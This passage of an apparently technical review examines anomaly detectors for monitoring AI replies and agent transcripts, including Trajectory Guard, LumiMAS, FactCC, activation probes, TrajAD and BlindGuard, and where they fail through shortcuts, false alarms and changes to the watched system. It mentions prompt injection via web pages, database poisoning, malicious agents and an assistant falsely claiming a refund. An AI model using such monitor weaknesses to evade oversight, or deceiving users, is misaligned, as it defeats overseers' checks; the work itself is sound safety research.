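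Windows are more useful in long transcripts, but they also raise more false alarms there. Five anomalous tokens in a 20,000-token transcript raise the overall average by only 0.0015 nats. A normal transcript of that length would contain, on average, 0.34 windows above 8, so the threshold has to be higher for longer transcripts. In practice it would have to be higher still, because hard-to-predict tokens often come in runs, as in a block of code. The developer can allow for this by setting the threshold from the highest window score in each of many normal transcripts of similar length.

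No choice of window helps if the bad tokens are unsurprising. A language model may assign high probability to the tokens in "I have refunded £20 to your card" even when the assistant has refunded nothing.

### Benchmarks made from topics

Researchers often test text detectors on a collection that people have already sorted into categories, treating one category as the anomaly. *AD-LLM* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2024) uses five such collections from an earlier benchmark: three of news articles, one of film reviews and one of text messages that includes spam. The training data contain only normal text. The paper compares language models with 18 trained detectors, some of which read the text directly while others use embeddings from a language model.

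Methods that compare an embedding with its neighbours did best. Yang and colleagues plot the average AUROC of eight detectors over the five collections. LUNAR, which uses a neural network to combine information from a graph of neighbouring texts, had the highest, at 82%. The local outlier factor, which checks whether a text lies in a sparser region than its neighbours, had 81%. An ordinary autoencoder had 73% and a variational one 63%. Deep SVDD and isolation forests were close to guessing, at 53% and 50%.

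An autoencoder can detect a change of topic, but other methods did better here. The leading methods compare each text with nearby examples, so they may cope better with normal data that form several clusters. They still flag many normal texts. LUNAR's area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on both recall and the share of flags that are correct, averaged only 0.48 out of 1.

Yang and colleagues also asked language models to score each text without any training, using one prompt that named only the normal categories and another that also named the anomalous category. The table compares the AUROC of OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the best trained detector on each collection.

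| Collection | Best trained detector | GPT-4o, normal categories only | GPT-4o, anomaly named too |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.3% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| BBC News | 97.3% | 95.7% | 99.2% |
| N24 News | 83.2% | 76.7% | 99.0% |
| IMDB film reviews | 73.7% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| SMS spam | 94.0% | 79.4% | 98.6% |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4o consistently outperforms the trained detectors holds only when the prompt names the anomaly, which is impossible for unforeseen failures. With only the normal categories in the prompt, GPT-4o beat the best of 18 detectors on two of the five collections. Adding GPT-4o's own descriptions of those categories to the prompt raised this to three. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o because the best detector was chosen after seeing the results, but GPT-4o may have seen some of these public collections in training.

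The two collections at the bottom of the table are the most informative about safety. In the news collections, anomalies differ in subject, which embeddings represent well. The film reviews share a subject and differ in whether the reviewer liked the film. On these reviews, the best trained detector scored only 73.7% and the second best 65.6%, although GPT-4o did fairly well. An honest reply and a deceptive one can also share a subject and differ in what they say about it, so a detector that compares embeddings may do poorly on them too.

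Among the trained detectors, DATE did best on spam, at 94.0%. This method, from Manolache and colleagues, replaces words in normal text and learns to spot the replacements. The best embedding method shown, the local outlier factor, reached 78.6%. Word replacement therefore helped on a task where the anomalies differed in purpose and not only in topic. But spam often has distinctive wording, which a false claim in an assistant's usual style would lack.

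None of these collections contains an AI system's unsafe replies, and most of the anomalies are harmless. Like the near-OOD tests described at the start, these collections show which methods recognise a category missing from the training data. Feng and colleagues ran a more direct test by trying perplexity and Mahalanobis distance on actual safety failures.

To test whether generated data helps developers with few normal examples, Yang and colleagues cut the training data and had GPT-4o write extra normal texts. The added texts raised the autoencoder's average AUROC from 56% to 74%, about the same as with the full data, but lowered the local outlier factor's from 70% to 62%. They suggest that the generated texts made its estimates of local density less precise. Developers therefore can't assume that generated normal data will help the detectors that otherwise do best.

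### Trajectory Guard and the plans of agents

Agent transcripts have more structure than ordinary text, because the order of steps matters and each step should serve the task. Laksh Advani's *Trajectory Guard* first tests a method that ignores the order. It averages the embeddings of the steps in an agent's plan and gives the result to three standard detectors. In a ten-step plan, one bad step moves the average only a tenth as far as it moves that step's own embedding, so this method has the same weakness as average perplexity.

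The normal plans came from two collections, one of short commands for business tasks such as banking and telecoms, and one of structured calls to software tools. To make anomalies, Advani asked GPT-5 to insert one to three steps that looked plausible but didn't belong. For example, it added "Check for scheduled tower maintenance" to a plan for changing a customer's phone service. The test set had 836 of these altered plans and 1,000 normal ones.

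A detector that flagged every plan in this test would have an F1 score of about 0.63. The variational autoencoder reached 0.69, the one-class support vector machine 0.55 and the isolation forest 0.53. The reported precision and recall imply that the support vector machine flagged about 73% of normal plans and 71% of altered ones. The isolation forest flagged a larger share of normal plans than of altered ones.

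Trajectory Guard's recurrent autoencoder reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the sequence of step embeddings, which gives a reconstruction loss. A separate network turns the task description into 128 numbers as well. A second loss then brings each task close to its own plan and pushes it away from other plans. If t is the task's vector, s⁺ the vector of its own plan and s⁻ the vector of another plan, this loss is

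max(0, d(t, s⁺) − d(t, s⁻) + 1).

If the right plan is 0.4 units from the task and a wrong one is 1.1 units away, the matching loss is 0.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 0.3. It reaches zero once the wrong plan is at least 1 unit further from the task than the right one. The total loss is the matching loss plus half the reconstruction loss.

Advani didn't need faulty plans to train the detector, but it does learn from synthetic anomalies, made by pairing each task with a normal plan for another task in the same training batch. These pairs teach the detector about plans that don't fit the task at all, which may not be enough for it to catch a plan that fits except for one dangerous step. Some pairs may also be mislabelled, because similar tasks can have interchangeable plans.

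Advani measured what each loss contributes on a balanced validation set:

| Training loss | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.75 |
| Matching only | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced set, so reconstruction alone was only a modest improvement. Adding reconstruction to matching raised F1 by 0.10, which suggests it detects something the matching loss misses. But all three scores come from the validation set, which Advani also used to choose the model and its threshold, so they may be a little high. This also means the 0.75 isn't directly comparable with the variational autoencoder's 0.69, which comes from the test set.

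The full detector did perform well on the test set, with an F1 of 0.92 on altered plans. It caught 91% of them, and the reported figures imply a false positive rate of about 5%. If one plan in a hundred were faulty, about one flag in six would be correct. The detector's threshold also depended on synthetic anomalies, because Advani chose the value that gave the best F1 on validation plans that GPT-5 had altered in the same way. A developer with only normal plans would have to choose the threshold differently and might get a worse balance of errors.

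Plan length may have made the test easier. Inserting steps makes a plan longer, and the detector rebuilds long plans less accurately because it compresses every plan into 128 numbers. Advani reports that this raises the error on long valid plans and that F1 falls from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten. Some altered plans may therefore have scored highly because they were longer, not because the new steps were out of place. Replacing steps instead of inserting them would separate the two explanations.

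Advani also tested the detector on failures he hadn't created himself. It caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a collection of logs from multi-agent systems. Neither test included normal runs, so the results don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would have caught 100%. The runs also came from systems absent from the training data, so the detector may have flagged some of them only because they were unfamiliar. Testing it on successful runs from the same systems would show whether it did.

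Language models were competitive without training for this task. Gemini Flash 1.5 had an F1 of 0.95 on the altered plans and caught 91% and 100% of the external failures. Trajectory Guard's main advantage was speed. It took about 32 milliseconds per plan on a GPU, while the fastest language model that Advani timed took 557 milliseconds. This speed matters if the monitor has to approve a plan before the agent acts.

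### LumiMAS and the lessons of software logs

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025) applies reconstruction to complete runs of multi-agent systems. One autoencoder rebuilds measurements of each agent's work, such as how long it took, how many tokens it used and how often its tools failed. Another rebuilds embeddings of what the agents wrote. A third combines the compressed codes from the other two. Solomon and colleagues trained separate detectors for each application on normal runs, then tested them on 100 failed runs and 100 normal ones for each type of failure.

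They also tested LogBERT, a detector developed for software logs. It learns to predict hidden entries in normal logs from the remaining entries, so its predictions should be worse when events occur in an unexpected order. The third comparison was GPT-4o, prompted to judge each agent's input and output. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, and the row for instructions in the user's request averages three attacks.

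| Failure | Combined autoencoder | LogBERT | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers | 65% / 12% | 42% / 41% | 21% / 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% / 33% | 89% / 87% | 93% / 11% |
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 84% / 24% | 87% / 72% | 90% / 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% / 6% | 97% / 5% | 97% / 87% |
| False information planted in a database | 61% / 65% | 86% / 40% | 89% / 30% |

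The combined autoencoder worked well against malicious web pages, which lured agents into following a series of deceptive links. But it flagged normal runs slightly more often than runs with a poisoned database. The autoencoder that used only the agents' text did better on poisoned databases, with 71% recall and a 28% false positive rate. Results also varied by application. In a story-writing system, the combined autoencoder caught 99% of runs with planted misinformation and flagged 1% of normal runs. When the agents used o3-mini instead of GPT-4o mini, its recall on made-up answers fell to 59% and its false positive rate rose to 38%.

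LumiMAS reduces an agent's run to a record much like a software log, with events such as "agent started", "tool used" and "agent finished". The log detector LogBERT did very well when an attack changed the pattern of events, as the endless links did, but badly when the agents took their usual steps and wrote something false or biased. A log detector may therefore work better on an agent that gets stuck or does things in a strange order than on one that carries out a bad instruction while taking its usual steps.

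Some of LogBERT's false alarms probably come from how Solomon and colleagues set the thresholds. They chose the value with the best F1 on a validation set in which half the runs were failures. Flagging every run in such a set gives an F1 of 0.67, so if the scores contain little information, the best threshold may flag almost everything. In the story-writing system, LogBERT flagged every run. With a threshold set on normal runs alone, it would have raised fewer false alarms but probably missed most of the failures. LumiMAS's own detectors also used these validation failures, which a developer facing an unforeseen failure wouldn't have.

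The combined autoencoder flagged 26.7% of normal runs on average across the seven failure tests, counting the three request attacks separately. Solomon and colleagues then passed flagged runs to a language model, which sorted them into known kinds of failure or labeled them harmless. This cut false positives by about 60%. But it makes the method depend on a list of expected failures again, and the language model often misclassified attacks as ordinary errors.

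A monitor also has to keep working when the system it watches changes. Solomon and colleagues trained a detector on a travel-planning system, then made two harmless changes to the system without retraining the detector.

| Change to the system | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 25% |
| Reworded one agent's description | 90% | 27% |
| Gave the agents a new weather tool | 100% | 89% |

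After the agents gained the weather tool, the detector flagged nearly nine in ten normal runs. It worked as trained, because the new runs were unlike its training data, but the flags were useless as warnings of failure. Guard models can also misjudge unfamiliar behaviour, but a normal-only detector is designed to flag every large departure from its training data.

Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining after changes like this and say it takes only about five minutes on a graphics processor, but collecting the data takes longer. They simulated over 2,000 normal runs for each application, and a developer would have to produce new runs with the new tool and check that they were safe before the monitor became useful again.

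## Whether detectors trained on synthetic anomalies catch real failures in text

Suppose the shop from the earlier example has thousands of good replies and no bad ones. The developer uses a language model to write 1,000 replies that announce a refund nobody requested, then trains a detector to tell these from the shop's own replies. The detector makes no mistakes on 200 more synthetic replies. It may have learned to check whether the customer asked for a refund. But if the language model often opens with "Great news!" and the shop's assistant never does, the detector may have learned only to look for that phrase, in which case it would miss a real reply that announces a refund nobody requested.

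Even crude synthetic anomalies sometimes work. Manolache and colleagues trained a detector on random word replacements, and it caught changes of topic. But testing on more synthetic anomalies can't show whether a detector relies on traces of the method used to make them, because the new ones contain the same traces, so the test has to use failures that real systems produced.

Even a detector that relies on no shortcut can miss real failures if its training data didn't cover them. For example, a detector that has correctly learned to recognize unwanted refunds may still miss a false delivery date because no training example contained one. It matters whether a shortcut or a gap in coverage explains a poor result, because a developer can fix a shortcut by making the anomalies more carefully, but a gap requires more kinds of anomaly.

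### A shortcut with a perfect score

An earlier example showed that averaged embeddings can be easy to spot by their distance from the centre. If the embedding model scales every vector to length 1, as many do, the shortcut can be complete. Suppose two normal replies have the perpendicular embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. In general, if two unit vectors have cosine similarity s and the developer mixes them in shares θ and 1 − θ, the length of the mixture is

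√(θ² + (1 − θ)² + 2θ(1 − θ)s).

A mixture of two unit vectors has a length below 1 unless the vectors are identical or one of them has all the weight. Even with 90% of the weight on one of two perpendicular vectors, the length is only 0.91.

A classifier can therefore separate normal replies from mixtures by length alone, and it will score almost perfectly on new mixtures too. But every real reply has length 1, whether it is honest or deceptive, so the same classifier would catch no real failures. Rescaling the mixtures to length 1 removes this shortcut, but others may remain.

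### Real outliers against generated ones

Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar problem when they added noise to normal images and used the noisy images as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting new anomalies.

They then tried a more sophisticated source, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They trained the GAN alongside the classifier, to produce images that are hard for it to classify. Finally, they fine-tuned this classifier on a large, varied collection of real images from the web, using the outlier exposure loss. The table gives the average AUROC on anomalies not seen in training.

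| Normal data | No outliers | Generated outliers | Generated, then real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 88.1% | 89.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 67.2% | 69.3% | 77.9% |

The generated images helped only slightly. On CIFAR-10 they even raised the false positive rate at 95% recall from 32.3% to 37.3%, while the real images cut it to 11.8%. The GAN's inventors had reported better results, but they tuned the GAN separately for each kind of test anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings throughout, which is a fairer test for a developer who doesn't know which anomalies the detector will face.

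Variety seems to explain part of the advantage of real outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5% with ten categories of these images, 85.1% with 30, and 85.3% with 50, so going beyond 30 barely helped.

This comparison covered only images, because the GAN couldn't generate text reliably, and a 2018 image generator is weak evidence about what a current language model can write. The closest comparisons on text are by Xu and colleagues and Abbas and colleagues, who also found that real examples generally beat generated ones on near-OOD data. But their real examples came from the same category or dataset as the test data, and a developer facing an unforeseen failure wouldn't have such examples. Their results show how much worse detectors do when generated text replaces ideal training data.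 Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, showed that real data can help even when they have little to do with the anomalies in the test.

In one check on text, the choice of real outliers mattered little. With film reviews as the normal data, replacing Wikipedia sentences with old books from Project Gutenberg raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 90.1%. But those detectors may mostly have learned to recognise where a text came from.

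### When 64 random photographs are enough

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, challenged the idea that a detector needs a large or carefully chosen set of anomalies. They treated one category of images at a time as normal and the other categories in the test as anomalies. They then trained an ordinary classifier to tell the normal images from random photographs that excluded the test categories.

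On 30 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the ordinary classifier reached an average AUROC of 97.7% with the full set of outliers, compared with 85.7% for the best earlier method. It still beat that method with only 64 outliers. On CIFAR-10, it reached 96.1% with the full set, compared with 90.1% for the best detector trained on normal data alone. Outliers from a single category also worked surprisingly well.

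Ruff and colleagues suggest that a photograph contains information at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape, so each one supplies many examples of what "not normal" looks like. To test this, they blurred the outliers, which removes fine detail, and even slight blurring made detection worse. Their explanation could account for this result, but so could a difference in sharpness. If the normal photographs are sharp and the outliers are blurred, a classifier can learn to separate them by sharpness alone, which won't help it detect sharp anomalies.

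The result supports the argument that a few examples can provide enough contrast, but the 64 photographs were real. The result also depends on the kind of anomaly. A follow-up, *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022), found that random photographs are not very informative on MVTec-AD, a collection of images of manufactured goods where the detector has to find defects in objects that otherwise look normal.

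A text on a new topic may be like a photograph of a new object, since it can differ from normal text in vocabulary, phrasing and structure at once. An unsafe reply may be more like a photograph of a defective product. For example, a wrong dose in an otherwise sound medical answer changes only one number, and training on 64 random web pages would do little to help a detector catch it. Ruff and colleagues didn't test text, and they don't claim their approach solves anomaly detection in general.

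### FactCC and the errors of real summarisers

Factual errors in machine-written summaries resemble unsafe replies more closely, because a fluent summary can contain one false claim among many true ones. Researchers have also labelled real errors by hand, so they can check whether detectors trained on artificial errors catch them.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built a detector called FactCC. It reads a news article and one sentence of a summary, and predicts whether the article supports the sentence. To make the training data, they took sentences from news articles and altered them by rule:

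1. Translate a sentence into another language and back, which rewords it. Label both the original and the reworded version correct.
2. Make false copies by swapping a name, number or date for another one in the article, changing a pronoun, or adding or removing "not". Label these incorrect.
3. Randomly repeat or delete words in correct and incorrect examples alike.

Because of the first and third steps, clumsy editing appears in both classes. If every altered sentence were false, a detector could classify sentences by their clumsy editing and ignore the article.

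This produced 1,003,355 training examples. The researchers tested FactCC on 503 sentences from real summarisers, which they labelled themselves. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct sentences and its accuracy on incorrect ones, was 74.15%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same model got only about 52% when trained on human-labelled data for two related tasks, logical inference and fact-checking. Artificial errors designed for this task were therefore much more useful for training than human-labelled data from the related tasks.

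The headline figure doesn't show how many errors FactCC missed. *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval* (2022) reports that the test set contains 62 incorrect sentences and 441 correct ones. Together with FactCC's F1 score of 0.51, these counts imply that it caught 36 of the 62 errors (58% recall) and wrongly flagged 43 correct sentences (a false positive rate of about 10%). Slightly fewer than half of the sentences it flagged were incorrect, in a test set where about one sentence in eight was incorrect. If only 1% of sentences were incorrect, about 6% of those it flagged would be, at the same recall and false positive rate.

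Kryściński and colleagues studied the mistakes of real summarisers before writing the rules for FactCC's training data. Most of FactCC's own mistakes still involved summaries that violate common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to produce by rule.

### The same data on a different kind of summary

Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested whether training detectors on artificial errors would work for another style of summary. FactCC's articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose summaries stay close to the article's wording. They added XSum, a collection of BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary that combines information from different parts of the article.

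They compared two ways to make artificial errors. One used FactCC's rules. The other had a language model paraphrase a correct summary and took its tenth-best paraphrase, on the assumption that a low-ranked paraphrase is more likely to introduce an error. They trained three detector designs on each kind of data, separately for each news collection. They also trained the same designs on 2,000 XSum examples that people had labelled. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy on real errors.

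| Training data | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made by rule | 72.3–76.7% | 50.9–53.6% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 64.4–72.1% | 51.6–54.2% |
| Human-labelled XSum examples | 55.9% (best design) | 65.6–78.7% |

The CNN and Daily Mail detectors were consistently more than 90% accurate on new artificial errors like those they had trained on, but their accuracy fell by roughly 15 points or more on real errors. The XSum detectors trained on artificial errors were also very accurate on new artificial errors, but barely better than guessing on real ones. A developer who tested only on artificial errors would have thought that all of these detectors worked.

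Much of this happens because the synthetic errors leave out kinds of mistakes that real models make. When Goyal and Durrett examined 100 summaries of XSum articles by BART, a widely used language model, 60% of the errors added information that was not in the article. FactCC's rules can change a name or reverse a claim, but they can't add a new event, such as a press conference. In the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, errors often came from compressing or merging sentences. In one summary, two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were actually in hospital after a trip there. Swapping one name for another would rarely produce a mistake like that.

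Detectors trained on paraphrases written by a language model did slightly worse on CNN and Daily Mail summaries than detectors trained on rule-generated errors, and no better overall on XSum. The paraphrases should have been more realistic, but fluency isn't enough if the errors differ from the ones real summarizers make.

Some of the XSum result may be due to bad labels. An earlier study found that 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported or incorrect information, yet both recipes treat these summaries as correct. The detectors may therefore have learned to accept the errors they were supposed to catch. Normal-only detectors have the same contamination problem, and better synthetic anomalies wouldn't solve it.

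The results in the last row of the table don't all count against artificial data. Detectors trained on real XSum errors did far better on XSum summaries than those trained on artificial errors, particularly with the design that used labels for individual words. But the best of the detectors trained on real errors scored only 55.9% on CNN and Daily Mail summaries, where a detector trained on artificial errors scored 76.7%. Real failures from one system can be less useful for learning to detect another system's failures than artificial ones designed for that other system.

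Real errors also helped researchers choose which version of a detector to keep, since detectors change during training. For the CNN and Daily Mail tests, both teams chose the version that did best on a separate set of real, hand-labelled sentences. Goyal and Durrett found that accuracy on artificial errors stayed constant during training while accuracy on real errors fluctuated widely. A developer without any real failures couldn't tell a good version from a bad one, and might do worse than these results suggest.

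A detector trained on synthetic errors that copy one generation of models may learn to catch mistakes that the next generation rarely makes. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a benchmark of annotated errors, found that older recurrent networks made a higher share of grammatical errors than newer designs. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) combined nine annotated datasets and found that the mix of error types changes over time. The mix also differs between datasets of annotated output from the same summarisers, so some of the variation comes from how people define and label the errors.

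### Detectors that read activations

More recent detectors use a model's activations instead of its words. Researchers hope that the model already represents properties such as danger or dishonesty, so a simple probe can learn to detect them from artificial examples.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training examples in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. It varied their subject, tone, length and language. The researchers ran each text through a model called Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the activations a₁, …, a_n that it produced for the n tokens. Their main probe gives token i the weight

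wᵢ = exp(q·aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·aⱼ)

and then computes the score

σ(Σᵢ wᵢ (v·aᵢ)).

Training adjusts only two lists of numbers. The first, q, determines how much each token counts, and the second, v, determines how strongly the token suggests high stakes.

On new text from GPT-4o, the AUROC was above 99%. It averaged 91.6% on six outside datasets, including medical notes, social media posts and harmful requests. The summary detectors had a much larger drop, although the tasks and measures differ. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. The best language model tested, which takes much more compute to run, caught 55%.

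The probe shows clear signs of relying on shortcuts. McKenzie and colleagues found that it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not when they removed the word "emergency". The formula allows a single word to have this effect. Suppose "emergency" gets 80% of the weight and contributes a value of 3, while the other tokens share 20% and average −2. The total is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe flags the question. Without "emergency", the other tokens would get all the weight, so the total would be −2 and the score about 0.12.

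The training data made this more likely. A classifier that only counted words was 88.9% accurate on that data, using words like "crisis" and "crucial" as signs of high stakes and "minor" and "delightful" as signs of low stakes. The researchers removed the examples with the most misleading words, but some of the problem remained. The probe had still learned more than vocabulary, because it did far better on the outside datasets than a classifier built from word statistics.

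The outside tests were also easier than real use. GPT-4o wrote the training data and labelled the test data, so the probe could score well by reproducing how GPT-4o classifies stakes, though when the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with its labels about 87% of the time. They also removed ambiguous cases, which a deployed monitor can't do.

Adding just 32 real, labelled examples from the datasets used for testing raised the probes' average AUROC, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. A probe trained on both real and artificial examples did better than one trained only on real examples, even with 256 of them. This is good evidence for starting with artificial data and adding real cases as they appear.

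The experiment is less informative about a model's own misbehaviour. The training text was off-policy, meaning that it was written by another model, GPT-4o, rather than by Llama, the model being monitored. Llama's activations may be different when it reads about a deception than when it deceives someone. "High-stakes" also describes the situation rather than the quality of the answer, so a careful reply about chest pain should get a high score. McKenzie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's stakes ratings with measures of deception in several datasets. The two were positively correlated in some, had no clear relation in others and were negatively correlated in one.

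### Controls

Researchers can use several controls to find out whether a detector has learned what is wrong with an output:

1. Match the two classes. If a language model writes the bad replies, it should write good ones as well, with the same length, tone and format. The shop's developer could ask for pairs of replies that differ only in whether the customer requested the refund.
2. Train a deliberately crude classifier on the same data, using only word counts or length. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the anomalies are too easy to spot.
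3. Write the test anomalies with a second generator and a different prompt. A large drop suggests that the detector relied on the first generator's habits. A small drop is weaker evidence, since two language models may share habits.
4. Leave whole types of failure out of training. For example, a researcher could train FactCC without number swaps and test it on them. This measures gaps in coverage, but all the types may still share traces of the same recipe.
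5. Test on real failures, together with acceptable outputs from the same system, and don't use either to choose the detector or its threshold.

The last control is the most convincing and the hardest to carry out. FactCC's test had only 62 real errors, so its 58% recall has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 70%. Measuring that recall to within 5 points would take about 375 errors. If one output in 10,000 were unsafe, a developer would have to review nearly four million outputs to find that many. Reviewing only flagged outputs would be much faster, but the sample would leave out the failures that the detector misses.

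## Whether agent monitors can be trained on transcripts with injected faults

Kryściński and colleagues knew which sentences in FactCC's training data were false because they had inserted the errors themselves. A developer can insert faults into agent transcripts in the same way. Suppose the shop's assistant is now an agent that answers a question about a parcel by finding the order, reading the delivery record and writing a reply. If the developer changes the second step so that the agent reads another customer's record, the developer knows that the run is faulty and where the fault is without anyone having to read the transcript.

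A transcript also contains evidence that a conversation lacks, such as tool results. In the earlier example of the support reply, the transcript would include the delivery record, so a detector could catch the wrong delivery day.

Injecting a fault is difficult because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the developer changes only step 2, the agent reads the wrong customer's record but still gives the right delivery date. A real agent would almost never do that, and a detector could learn to look for the mismatch instead of the wrong lookup. The developer therefore has to make the rest of the run follow from the fault.

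### Changing one step and letting a model finish the run

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, start with successful runs from an existing collection called AgentBank. The runs cover 13 tasks in reasoning, maths, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, where an agent carries out physical jobs such as cleaning. The researchers use a model to discard runs with unsound reasoning, then make a faulty copy of each remaining run:

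1. Pick a step, preferably in the middle of the run, and introduce a fault there.
2. Have a language model write the remaining steps, with an instruction to stay consistent with the fault.
3. Label the run as anomalous and record the altered step as the location.

They use three groups of faults, in roughly equal numbers.

| Fault | How they introduce it |
|---|---|
| Task failure | Replace sound reasoning with a flawed argument, or make the agent use the wrong tool or invalid settings |
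| Inefficiency | Insert a loop or detour that doesn't change the outcome |
| Unwarranted continuation | Remove a tool the task needs, or announce that the task is complete, and have the agent carry on anyway |

This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which Liu and colleagues paired with the original runs to form a dataset called TrajBench. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the automatic labels on the type of fault in 96.2% of cases and on its location in 94.5%. Labels can be much less reliable when a language model writes a whole example on request, as Xu and colleagues found with their generated news articles.

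The detector, also called TrajAD, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It reads a run and reports whether there is a fault and at which step. A developer could run the detector at regular intervals and, when it flags a fault, stop the agent and restart it from just before the fault.

### How well TrajAD finds the faults

The table compares TrajAD with four models not trained for this task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for faulty and normal runs. Exact localisation requires a model to name the right step and describe the error in words that overlap at least slightly with the reference answer.

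| Detector | Macro-F1 | Exact localisation |
|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 81.81% | 53.75% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.43% | 5.54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.90% | 5.81% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.20% | 9.07% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 30.65% | 3.28% |

Training on injected faults clearly helped a small model. But all four comparison models are also small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the table doesn't show that a trained detector beats a strong model with a good prompt. In the Trajectory Guard tests, Gemini Flash 1.5, which wasn't trained for the task, did slightly better than the trained detector.

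TrajAD also raises many false alarms. Its precision and recall suggest that it flagged roughly 17% of normal runs. If one run in a hundred were faulty, only about 5% of its flags would be correct.

The localisation measure requires a description of the fault because Liu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that models could score about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying the fault. This may be because the researchers favoured steps in the middle of a run, which makes the position easier to guess.

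The recipe may leave another shortcut for the detector, because the text before the fault comes from AgentBank and the text after it comes from the model that finished the run. A change of style could therefore mark the exact faulty step, and normal runs contain no such change. A developer could check for this by having the same model finish some normal runs from a random step without adding a fault. A detector that relied on the change of style would flag these runs too.

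TrajAD's macro-F1 rose to 85.31% with 50,000 training examples, then fell to 81.81% with the full set of about 60,000. Liu and colleagues describe the drop as negative transfer, meaning the added examples interfered with what the model had learned. But those examples came from the same process as the rest, so the drop may only reflect chance differences between training runs. If so, a gap of three or four points between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

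### New domains and new kinds of fault

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of TrajAD without any embodied tasks and tested it on those tasks. Its macro-F1 was 83.09%, almost the same as the 83.84% of the version trained on all five domains. The untrained Qwen3-4B scored 70.89%. Localisation fell much more, from 52.54% to 38.25%, but remained well above the untrained model's 11.48%.

This result is encouraging for developers who want to use an existing monitor on a new product. But the detector had seen every type of fault during training, so the experiment only tested how well it handles new domains. This is like training a monitor on wrong lookups in a clothing shop and testing it on wrong lookups in a furniture shop. The experiment doesn't show whether such a monitor would notice a new kind of fault, such as the clothing shop's agent finding the right order and then sending the customer's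 address to an outsider.

An unforeseen failure may well be a new kind of fault in a familiar domain. Researchers could test this case by training TrajAD on runs without loops and checking whether it detects loops. Even then, the faulty runs in training and testing would share the style of the model that finished them.

### Adding noise to what agents say

A developer can also perturb an agent's output without choosing a specific fault. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds. An attacker controls a few agents and tries to spread wrong answers or harmful actions through the group. The detector has to find those agents so the system can cut their links to the others.

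The researchers turn each agent's reply into an embedding xᵢ. They then pick some agents from normal discussions and add noise in a random direction:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α‖xᵢ‖ · εᵢ/‖εᵢ‖.

Here εᵢ is a vector of random numbers from a bell curve. Dividing it by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by α‖xᵢ‖ scales the noise to the size of the embedding. With α = 0.8, the value they use, an embedding of length 1 gets noise of length 0.8.

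A network then combines three things into a new vector zᵢ: the agent's own embedding, the average of its neighbours' embeddings and the average for the whole group. The training loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ (1/|Pᵢ|) Σⱼ log[ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / (exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)) ].

N is the number of agents, and sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between zᵢ and zⱼ. Pᵢ is the set of other agents with the same label (normal or noisy) as agent i. The sum over j covers the agents in Pᵢ, the sum over k covers those with the opposite label, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity.

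The loss is low when agents with the same label have similar vectors and agents with different labels don't. Suppose τ = 1 and normal agent i has a similarity of 0.9 to another normal agent and 0.5 to the only noisy agent. The pair of normal agents then contributes −log(2.46/(2.46 + 1.65)), or about 0.51. If training lowers agent i's similarity to the noisy agent to −0.5, the contribution falls to about 0.22.

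After training, the detector gives each agent the score

S(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

so an agent is suspicious if it differs from the rest of the group.

A classifier could use length as a shortcut to spot noisy embeddings, as it can with averaged ones. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given embedding. If every normal embedding has length 1, adding noise of length 0.8 therefore gives a length of about √(1 + 0.8²), or 1.28.

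### How BlindGuard compares with a supervised defence

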